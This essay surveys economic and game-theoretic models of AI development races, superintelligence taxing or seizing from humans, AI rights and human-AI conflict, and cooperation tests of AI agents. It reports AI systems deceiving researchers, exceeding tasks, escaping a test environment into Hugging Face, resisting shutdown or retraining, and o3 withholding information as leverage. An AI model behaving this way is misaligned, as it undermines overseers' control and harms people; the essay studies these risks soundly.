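A large enough advantage can make one side better off competing, despite these losses. Suppose only two designers want the 1,000-dollar contract. If they are equal, each spends 250 dollars and gains 250 on average after that expense, so both would prefer to toss a coin for the contract, since each would then gain 500 on average. But if AI makes one designer's proposals three times as likely to win as the other's, each spends about 188 dollars, and the stronger designer gains 562 on average while the weaker one gains 62. The stronger designer would then refuse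 the coin toss, even though the contest still wastes 375 dollars.

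## The race to build more powerful AI

A race to build more powerful AI might leave nothing to recover, whereas a designer who loses one contract can bid for the next and an overfished bay can recover. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. If the winner lost control of its system, the disaster could destroy the prize, the winner, its rivals and people who never took part. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is, so economists who model the race assume some level of danger and ask how hard rivals would race despite it.

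This work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model developers deciding how much safety to give up for speed. Each developer decides only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival. The results change a great deal when firms can watch each other and respond.

### Schmachtenberger's argument

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about the future of civilisation, makes a much broader claim, which Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* summarises as "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate."

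He explained his premises in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. People, companies and countries try to get ahead in ways that can harm outsiders or shared resources. When one of them gains an edge from a new technology, the others copy and improve it, so everyone becomes more powerful. The harm grows with their power, but the world can absorb only so much of it. Nobody can make the technology go away, so people must either stop playing win-lose games or eventually destroy themselves. Animals avoid this problem because predators and prey evolve slowly and together, whereas a lion that suddenly became a thousand times faster would eat every gazelle and then starve.

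His host, Jim Rutt, suggested a less radical answer, that governments make polluters pay for the harm they cause and keep money out of politics. Schmachtenberger replied that this could not work, partly because people with economic power tend to gain control of the laws meant to restrain them. Economists cannot settle that argument with models, but they can test one part of it, whether rivals who see the danger will keep going until disaster strikes.

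### How far two firms will go

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their AI at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. A firm's yearly profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. The technology level of the more advanced firm, called the frontier, determines the hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster permanently wipes out both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing AI, not using it, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits without risk.

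A firm whose rival has already stopped can raise its profit by a fraction g·dt by continuing for a short time dt, but it loses everything with probability λ·dt, where λ is the hazard. It should therefore continue only while g > λ. The discount rate cancels out because both the gain and the loss would be permanent.

For example, say two firms divide a fixed yearly prize, and firm 1's share is

e^(kt₁) / (e^(kt₁) + e^(kt₂)),

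where t₁ and t₂ are the firms' levels of technology, measured in years of progress. This is the same as Hirshleifer's difference formula for conflict, with k as decisiveness. A firm's proportional gain from going further is k times its rival's share. Let k be 0.2 and the hazard be 0.01t, so that it reaches 5% a year at level 5.

If the firms are level, each has half the prize and the gain is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The hazard reaches 0.1 at level 10. Beyond that level, if one firm stops, the other will too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither has a reason to go further, so the frontier can be no higher than 10. The frontier is lowest if one firm stops at level 0. The other's gain at level t is then 0.2/(e^(0.2t) + 1), which falls to the hazard at about 5.2. A closer rival would hold a larger share for the other firm to take, so the last firm to stop will always reach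 at least 5.2.

Between those limits, the firms either stop together at 10 or stop at different levels below it. For example, if one stopped at 8, the other would go on to about 9 and get 55% of the prize.

With a fixed prize, the firms would do best jointly if both stopped at 0. They split the prize equally whether they both stop at 0 or both stop at 10, but going to 10 carries a 39% chance of disaster. The table changes one condition at a time.

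| What changes | Best stopping point for both | Lowest and highest frontier | Chance of disaster at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.2 and 10 | 39% |
| Decisiveness doubles | 0 | 4.9 and 20 | 86% |
| Hazard doubles | 0 | 3.4 and 5 | 22% |
| Each year of progress also makes the prize 5% larger | 5 | 8.2 and 15 | 68% |

Doubling the hazard makes disaster less likely at the highest frontier because the firms stop at half the level. This happens only if they know how dangerous the technology is. If both believed the hazard was half its true value, they could go on to level 20 and face an 86% chance of disaster.

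These results support Schmachtenberger's premise that rivalry leads people to cause shared harm, since the firms go further than is good for either of them. But they don't support his conclusion that the process must end in ruin, because firms that can see each other stop once the danger outweighs the gain. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals keep pace, so their results are not evidence for the ratchet. They also assume that a firm that stops never restarts, so the model doesn't test whether people can give up a technology once they know how to build it.

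The danger might also continue after the firms stop, for example if the systems they had already built could still cause a disaster. A firm would then compare its gain with how much the danger would grow, rather than with how high it already was. A high but steady danger would not stop the race, because the firms would face it either way. They would also have less reason to be careful, because they would have less of a future to protect.

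### Slow news and low trust

When one firm stops racing, its rival may not find out right away. Until it does, the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

In one example, a firm's profit grows by 50% a year from its own progress and shrinks by 25% a year from its rival's. The hazard is 1, so a race ends in disaster after a year on average, and the firms discount the future at 10% a year. Racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. At a discount rate of 50%, the limit falls to three years. If news arrives within the limit, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like the other to stop first. Faster news reduces the gain from holding out.

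Low trust does more damage. The table shows what happens in the same example when news takes two years on average and a rival may be a firm that will never stop, perhaps because it thinks the danger is imaginary.

| Chance a firm gives that its rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Nobody stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, or both firms may race until disaster |
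| Above 17% | Two willing firms are unlikely to race forever (at most a 4% chance if each trusts the other 50%) |

These thresholds are low because the technology is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping the race is worth acting on. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, firms would need to put that chance at 38% or more for any equilibrium to involve stopping.

More transparency can keep both firms racing. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and the plan is for both to stop today. Measured in years of current profit, stopping is worth 10 if the rival stops too and 0.74 if it never does, or 1.48 on average. The firm could instead keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. If proof takes four years on average, waiting is worth 1.41, so the firm stops today. If proof takes one year, waiting is worth 1.63 because the firm spends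 less time in danger, so it waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither ever stops.

With this much trust, the plan works if news takes more than about two and a half years to arrive, and fails if it takes between six months and two and a half years. If it takes less than six months, a willing rival would follow so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore do harm, while large ones would help.

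Information about how advanced a rival is can also have opposite effects. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that two states can be more careful if they learn that they are far apart, but race harder if they learn that they are close. The paper also finds, as Fudenberg and Koh do, that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

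People in a laboratory behaved somewhat like the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move, and players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This suggests that a firm that falls behind may be the first to cut corners on safety. However, the participants were not running AI companies and did not risk a real disaster.

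### Speed against safety

Firms can decide how carefully to develop AI as well as when to stop. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance that its AGI causes a disaster.

If more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. More firms also make the race worse in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With ten firms instead of two in the fixed-prize example, each would have only a tenth of the prize and more to take from the others. The highest possible frontier would rise from 10 to 18, and the chance of disaster at that frontier would rise from 39% to 80%.

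Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026). Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 200, and otherwise earns the winner 100. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival wins, a firm still faces the risk of disaster but gets no prize, so losing is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80. Each firm would rather win than lose, so they all race, though they would all be better off at 0 if nobody built AGI.

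*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about why fear of disaster may fail to slow a race. A firm loses the same 80 in a disaster whoever builds the system, so the disaster doesn't affect its comparison between winning and losing. This argument assumes that someone else will go ahead if the firm stops. If stopping would persuade its rivals to stop too, the firm has to take the disaster into account, which is why firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stop.

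More resources per firm always speed up AGI, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above it, they make a disaster more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many firms and increase it when there are few.

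Mergers can reduce the danger by leaving fewer firms in the race, but they also weaken the competition that keeps prices down, which the model leaves out. A firm that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect. Each policy improves welfare only under some conditions, so a government would need to know roughly how many serious competitors there are and how dangerous those competitors think AGI is. The model also suggests that a company may sincerely want regulation while racing as hard as it can, because rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure to cut corners.

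### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or a race worth winning

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which building AGI is best whatever the other side does. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that countries that take superintelligence seriously will also see that falling months behind could leave them behind forever. In a tight race, either side could break an agreement and dash for a decisive lead, and fear that the other might do so would be enough to undo the agreement.

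Hunter Ash, another supporter of racing, argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AGI. A country can deter an attack by having nuclear weapons without using them, but he says building AGI is the same act as using it. If a rival built AGI in secret and kept control of it, a country that had held back could not retaliate. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

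*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this with a simple model. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. The winner of a race gains W and the loser loses the same amount. With probability q, the winner loses control and both sides get a much worse outcome, D. If the other side holds back, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − q|D|, so holding back is better when

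q > W / (W + |D|).

The table uses W = 10 and D = −90, so a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the crossover is at q = 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and a stag hunt above it, where each side wants to hold back if the other does. In the stag hunt, a side should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is at least (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

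| Chance of losing control | Build alone | Both build | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | None is enough |
| 12% | −2 | −10.8 | −19.6 | 81% |
| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |

Ash's figure of 50% would be right if a disaster were only as bad as winning is good. His disagreement with the essay is therefore partly about how much worse it would be for everyone to lose control than for one side to win. The essay shows that fear of losing the race cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the crossover doesn't depend on the harm from losing. That harm does affect how much confidence each side needs. If it were 30 instead of 10, the figure in the last row would rise from 44% to 62%. A stag hunt therefore leaves room for an agreement but may still require a lot of trust, and Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating applies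 most strongly when it does.

The essay also assumes that the chance of losing control is the same whether both sides race or one builds alone. That seems doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time and money for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on it. Suppose the chance is 15% in a race but only 8% when one side builds alone and can take its time. Building alone is then worth 2 instead of −5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If the chance in a race is 20%, each side would rather let the other build alone than race. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

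Some people think the race is worth running. Suppose the payoff for losing were only −4, perhaps because the winner would share most of the benefits, and the chance of disaster were 1%. Each side would then expect to gain about 2 even if both built, so neither would want a mutual pause. A reader of the essay added that leaders may value a pause at less than 0 if they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age.

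*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing believe, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a country that races to protect itself from a rival may cause a race that would not otherwise have happened.

The game may also change over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's fixed-prize example, a firm below level 5.2 would continue whatever its rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while a firm above level 10 would want to stop if its rival did, as in a stag hunt. People may disagree about which game the race resembles partly because they disagree about how dangerous the next step is.

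### What developers say and do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In the same answer, he said it had always been his dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Hassabis in another discussion that a slightly slower pace would be better for the world. But he said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, and in remarks quoted by The AI Daily Brief, he blamed geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace.

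Transformer called this a prisoner's dilemma, but the statements fit a stag hunt equally well. In both games, each side prefers a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in whether a company would secretly continue if its rivals had really stopped, and nobody at Davos answered that question.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, since it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. We would expect to hear this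 from firms that lack a way to check on each other.

Companies do sometimes hold back on their own, though. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI gave up a product that people expected to be much better at working without human help, so competition did not override every safety concern.

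This is weaker evidence that a company would leave the race. An unreliable model could harm OpenAI's customers and reputation, so the company had reasons to hold it back even if its rivals did nothing in return. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so delaying a release while continuing to build better systems would not reduce the danger.

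OpenAI went somewhat further after a security breach in July, when two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the two, an internal research prototype, and cut off researchers' access to it. That stopped work with one dangerous system but did not stop the company from developing others. If a company publicly cut back its largest training runs and a close rival did the same, that would be a clearer sign that restraint can spread.

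## When a stronger party gains by sparing a weaker one

The restraints described so far mostly depend on the weaker side being able to hit back. A fishing firm can send out extra boats, and a village can post guards. People facing an army may have no such option, and people facing a superintelligence might not either. But even a party too strong to punish may take less than it could, because people who lose everything produce little for it to take next year.

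### Bandits who settle down

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continually.

Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People then have little reason to produce. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can take part of the output every year, and people will still work because the rest is theirs.

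Suppose a village lands 100 tonnes of fish a year when it keeps the whole catch, and one tonne less for each percentage point a ruler takes. If he takes 90%, the catch is 10 tonnes and he gets 9. If he takes 50%, the catch is 50 tonnes and he gets 25, which is the most he can get. At that rate he also gets half of any increase in the catch, so he will spend a tonne of fish on patrols or a harbour whenever that raises the catch by at least two tonnes. Olson calls this stake in the output of a whole society an encompassing interest. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

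The villagers still keep only 25 tonnes of a possible 100. They would do better under rulers who also fished for a living. If the ruling group earned a third of the income left after tax, its best tax rate would be 25%, because a higher rate would reduce its earnings by more than it added in tax revenue. Olson uses this reasoning to argue that a democratic majority will usually take less than an autocrat, even if it is just as selfish.

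A settled bandit's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. If he thinks he will fall within a year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. His subjects therefore have good reason to wish him a long life. He can promise never to seize their property, but no court is strong enough to hold him to it. His restraint also depends on his wanting revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples.

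### A superintelligence that lives off people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies this logic to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson then makes people's position worse one step at a time.

At first, governments can still punish theft, and they will do so if ignoring it would cost them more. Suppose a theft costs people 100 million dollars. If recovering the zinc and punishing the thief would cost 60 million, the threat of punishment is believable, so the superintelligence buys its zinc. If it would cost 150 million, the superintelligence steals the zinc because it doesn't expect to be punished.

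Next, suppose no government can punish it, but several equally strong superintelligences control different areas and people can move some of their production between them. The local one can take everything, which yields S once. People then leave, and it gets only s in each later period. Or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay, which yields T in every period. If δ is the weight it puts on the next period, skimming is at least as good when

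T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ).

This simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the weight must be at least 6/9, or two thirds. At that weight, both choices are worth 12. The threshold has the same form as the one in the fishing bay, but here only one side needs to be patient.

People have to be able to move, and a new ruler has to take less than the old one for moving to be worth the trouble. Miners can leave, but they cannot take the mine with them. Thompson suggests a rival ruler might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the rivals agreed to take everything, people would gain nothing by moving.

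In the third case, one superintelligence rules everywhere. The same formula applies, because people who have lost everything have less reason to mine. A patient ruler would therefore tax them, as Feng did. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful system more inclined to take everything at once.

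A long life does not guarantee patience, though. Suppose a superintelligence could double its resources every year by investing them. A tonne of zinc next year would be worth only half a tonne today, so its weight on the future would be 0.5 and it would take everything now. The model also leaves out the danger that people would build a rival, which the superintelligence might fear more than it values their taxes.

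Thompson's last case is a superintelligence that gets only one chance to take from people. If they mine a surplus, it will steal all of it, so they mine only enough for themselves. That leaves almost nothing worth stealing, and a superintelligence that wants more has to pay in advance. The idea comes from work by the economist Peter Leeson on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Let E be the value of the zinc it can buy, I what it could earn by ignoring people, and β the weight it puts on the delivery date. Paying in advance is worthwhile when

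β ≥ I / E.

If E is 5 and I is 3, the weight has to be at least 0.6. Below that, the superintelligence ignores people and they live at subsistence.

The last case assumes that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat any government could not force people to work. Thompson does discuss slavery, and argues that a patient owner would feed, treat and even educate its slaves if that raised their output.

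In Thompson's model, the worst outcome is total seizure, which happens only if people cannot credibly punish the superintelligence, they have nowhere else to go, and the superintelligence cares little about the future. These circumstances are narrower than those in the common argument, which holds that any powerful system with the wrong goals will destroy humanity. But some of the outcomes that count as better than total seizure are still terrible.

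### Trading with AI systems instead of fighting them

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals of their own. Under current law, such a system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't pursue its goals once someone switches it off or retrains it, so it has reason to resist. That gives people more reason to act quickly.

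Salib and Goldstein argue that this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the fishing bay. With the bay's payoffs, each side gets 3 if both keep the peace, but a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5.

Threatening the AI system with punishment would add little, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising not to switch it off would not help much either, because people could not make that promise credible as AI systems became more capable, and a right not to be switched off would benefit the AI system only at people's expense. The two sides could not rely on a peace contract, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue to enforce it.

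Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI system could then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and each one benefits both sides. If the prospect of further trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 6 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which a side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If trade added only 1, attacking would still be best. The case for these rights therefore depends heavily on how much the two sides can offer each other.

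Property might also help an AI system grow too powerful for any court to control. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of moderate power, since people can switch off weaker ones, and much stronger ones might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. They consider the rights insufficient for safety but necessary for any law that places duties directly on AI systems. A fine, for example, would do little to deter a system that owns nothing.

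### Why a bargain might fail

Most conflicts never become wars, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks whether this would hold between people and AI systems. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. War is then worth 40 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

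If both sides are optimistic, there may be no such split. When each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between people and AI systems. Test scores are hard to turn into a chance of victory, there are no past wars between them to learn from, the two sides may reason from evidence in different ways, and each would have reason to bluff.

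A shift in power can cause a war even if both sides agree about their chances. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning this year but only 10% next year, because AI is improving. Resources worth 100 are at stake each year, and a war this year would destroy a fifth of both years' resources and give the winner the rest. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to people. If they wait, the AI side could expect 72 from a war next year, so it would leave them at most 28. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would get only 128 in total. It could promise them more next year, but by then it would have no reason to keep the promise.

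Some compromises would shift power between people and AI systems. AI systems would become weaker if they accepted an off-switch and stronger if people let them improve themselves, so each side would worry about what might follow even a small concession. Wars between people and AI might also be harder to limit than wars between people. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare cities or stop at a border, but an AI side may have no cities or borders to offer in return.

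Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully, capping how fast they increase, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or a role in democratic politics. Trade could help too, because a rising power that profits from the existing arrangement has less reason to overturn it.

### When the weak produce too little

The arguments from taxation and trade assume that the weaker side produces something worth more to the stronger one than the resources it uses. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. A superintelligence might mine much faster than people, but mining would take time it could spend on something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. Salib and Goldstein also expect human labour to remain useful for longer than many people think.

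Comparative advantage implies that people would have something to sell, but not that they could sell it for enough to live on. People need food, land and energy, which an AI system could use for other things. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites an argument by the economic researcher Matthew Barnett that competition from AI could push wages below what a person needs to survive, because AI workers have no such minimum.

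So far, s was only 1, because people who had lost everything produced little. But suppose the superintelligence could cover their land with its own machines, raising s to 5 a year, while skimming people yields 4. Then no amount of patience would make skimming worthwhile. A patient superintelligence would have even more reason to take the land, since it would give more weight to the machines' future output.

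People who produce nothing a stronger party wants may be safe from it, as long as it doesn't want their land. Olson notes that hunting and gathering bands had little reason to conquer each other or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. Similarly, Thompson argues that a superintelligence that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, though it might still harm them through something like pollution. Thompson suggests that people could offer it something in return for stopping, but they would need to have something it wanted.

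### States and owners that no longer need workers

This objection also applies to powerful people who control AI. Governments and companies now depend on ordinary people much as Feng depended on his subjects. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence protects people as much as voting does. States need workers to tax and soldiers to fight, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

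AI could weaken each of these protections even if no AI system rebelled. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education. If machines did the policing, there would be no human officers to refuse an order. Competition would push firms and states to replace people with AI, because those that kept people in every job would fall behind.

People might remain comfortable while losing their influence, for example by living on government payments in an economy run mostly by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people would struggle to afford even food and energy because AI systems could outbid them for land and electricity.

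Drago and Laine call the loss of incentives to invest in people the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, in which countries that live off oil or minerals often have poorer citizens and worse governments than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Its long history of war makes it hard to know how much of this poverty is due to the minerals.

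Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over 8,000 dollars per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. So rulers whose income doesn't depend on their citizens don't always neglect them. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to threats of revolt, which led some rulers, including Oman's, to buy support with public services.

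Norway did even better, with an oil fund that holds more than 300,000 dollars per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

These cases suggest that people can share in wealth they don't produce if they can vote rulers out or threaten to overthrow them. Drago and Laine reply that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless. A ruler who had bought support with public services could then stop paying for them. Oil-rich states also have a reason to educate their people that AI-rich states would lack, since oil will run out and AI will not. These are good reasons to doubt that autocracies would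 follow Oman, but they are weaker for established democracies, where voters could tax AI profits or give everyone a share in AI companies before losing their influence.

### Signs to watch for, and whether people would resist

The share of national income that goes to workers roughly indicates how much an economy depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that the US share has been around 60% for over a century. On a narrower measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, it is now roughly half.

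The two figures use different measures, so the gap between them does not show that workers have lost ten percentage points. Pay can also rise while workers' share of income falls. If total income grows by 4% and the share drops from 50% to 49%, pay still rises by about 2%. A fall in the share would not be enough to show that AI had caused it. A long decline would fit the intelligence curse, but workers still receive about half of a very large income, and firms would not pay workers that much if they no longer needed them.

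Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies rose towards those levels while income tax shrank, that would be more direct evidence that governments needed workers less.

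Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen quietly. Jedlička argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. People also respond to what they expect. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, the belief that AI is about to make workers unnecessary could cause upheaval before AI can replace them.

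Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion against it. If Jedlička is right, a steady slide is less likely, but a good outcome still isn't certain, since resistance could also lead to serious conflict. The argument's strength probably depends on timing, because a general strike could force concessions from employers and governments that still need workers but would have much less effect once machines could do the work.

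## How AI agents behave in tests of cooperation

The models so far mostly assume that each party works out which action benefits it most and then takes it. Researchers can test whether AI agents do this by putting them in games and simulated workplaces. How well a group does depends on whether its members are willing to help each other, can coordinate, and can resist exploitation. In the fishing bay, a skipper who sends extra boats is unwilling to cooperate. Two skippers who both want to share the large net, but wait for each other at opposite ends of the bay, have failed to coordinate. A skipper who keeps holding back while the other firm races is easy to exploit. In each case someone earns less than they could have, so earnings alone don't show which problem occurred.

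### Helping when it costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents would help each other when they lost nothing by helping. Groups of ten agents, all running the same model, had 20 rounds to complete tasks. Each task needed four pieces of information, which other agents usually held. Agents could send each other copies of any information they had, and a public directory listed who had what. They were told to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue, but each agent earned money only from its own tasks. A group whose agents requested everything they needed and fulfilled every request could complete about 204 tasks.

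A group might fall short because its agents don't share or because they don't ask. To separate these causes, the researchers ran one version in which software sent all the necessary requests and another in which software answered them. The table shows output as a percentage of the best possible.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks, agents answer | Agents ask, software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
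| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when software answered its requests, but it did not share information. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed.

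The middle column reflects more than willingness. When software sent the requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%, although an equally willing agent should have done at least as well. The model had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, so something about the automated requests seems to have made it less helpful.

More capable models did not reliably cooperate more, and o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini. But with only eight models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between capability and cooperation.

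Small changes to incentives or instructions could greatly increase agents' output. Paying agents 1,000 dollars for each piece they shared, a tenth of what a task earned, nearly tripled o3's output, so a small payment was enough to overcome its tendency not to share. Telling agents exactly what to do (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit finished tasks) doubled GPT-5 mini's output.

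### When a longer memory makes things worse

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile because players remember how others behaved. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much memory helps by varying how many past rounds AI agents could see, from none to 80. Seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. With the fishing bay's payoffs, a 50% chance would be enough to sustain cooperation, so these agents had ample reason to cooperate.

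Agents that could see no history mostly defected, as theory would suggest. Cooperation was usually highest when they could see a few rounds. As the visible history grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The falls varied widely in size. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds of history and 21% with 80, while Mistral 7B's cooperation fell only from 38% to 35% in a game about trusting a partner with money.

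The problem was mainly the content of the history. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation, all five models they tested became much more cooperative. An agent that can see 80 rounds may keep punishing a defection long after it happened. The Grim rule has the same weakness, since one mistake ends cooperation for good.

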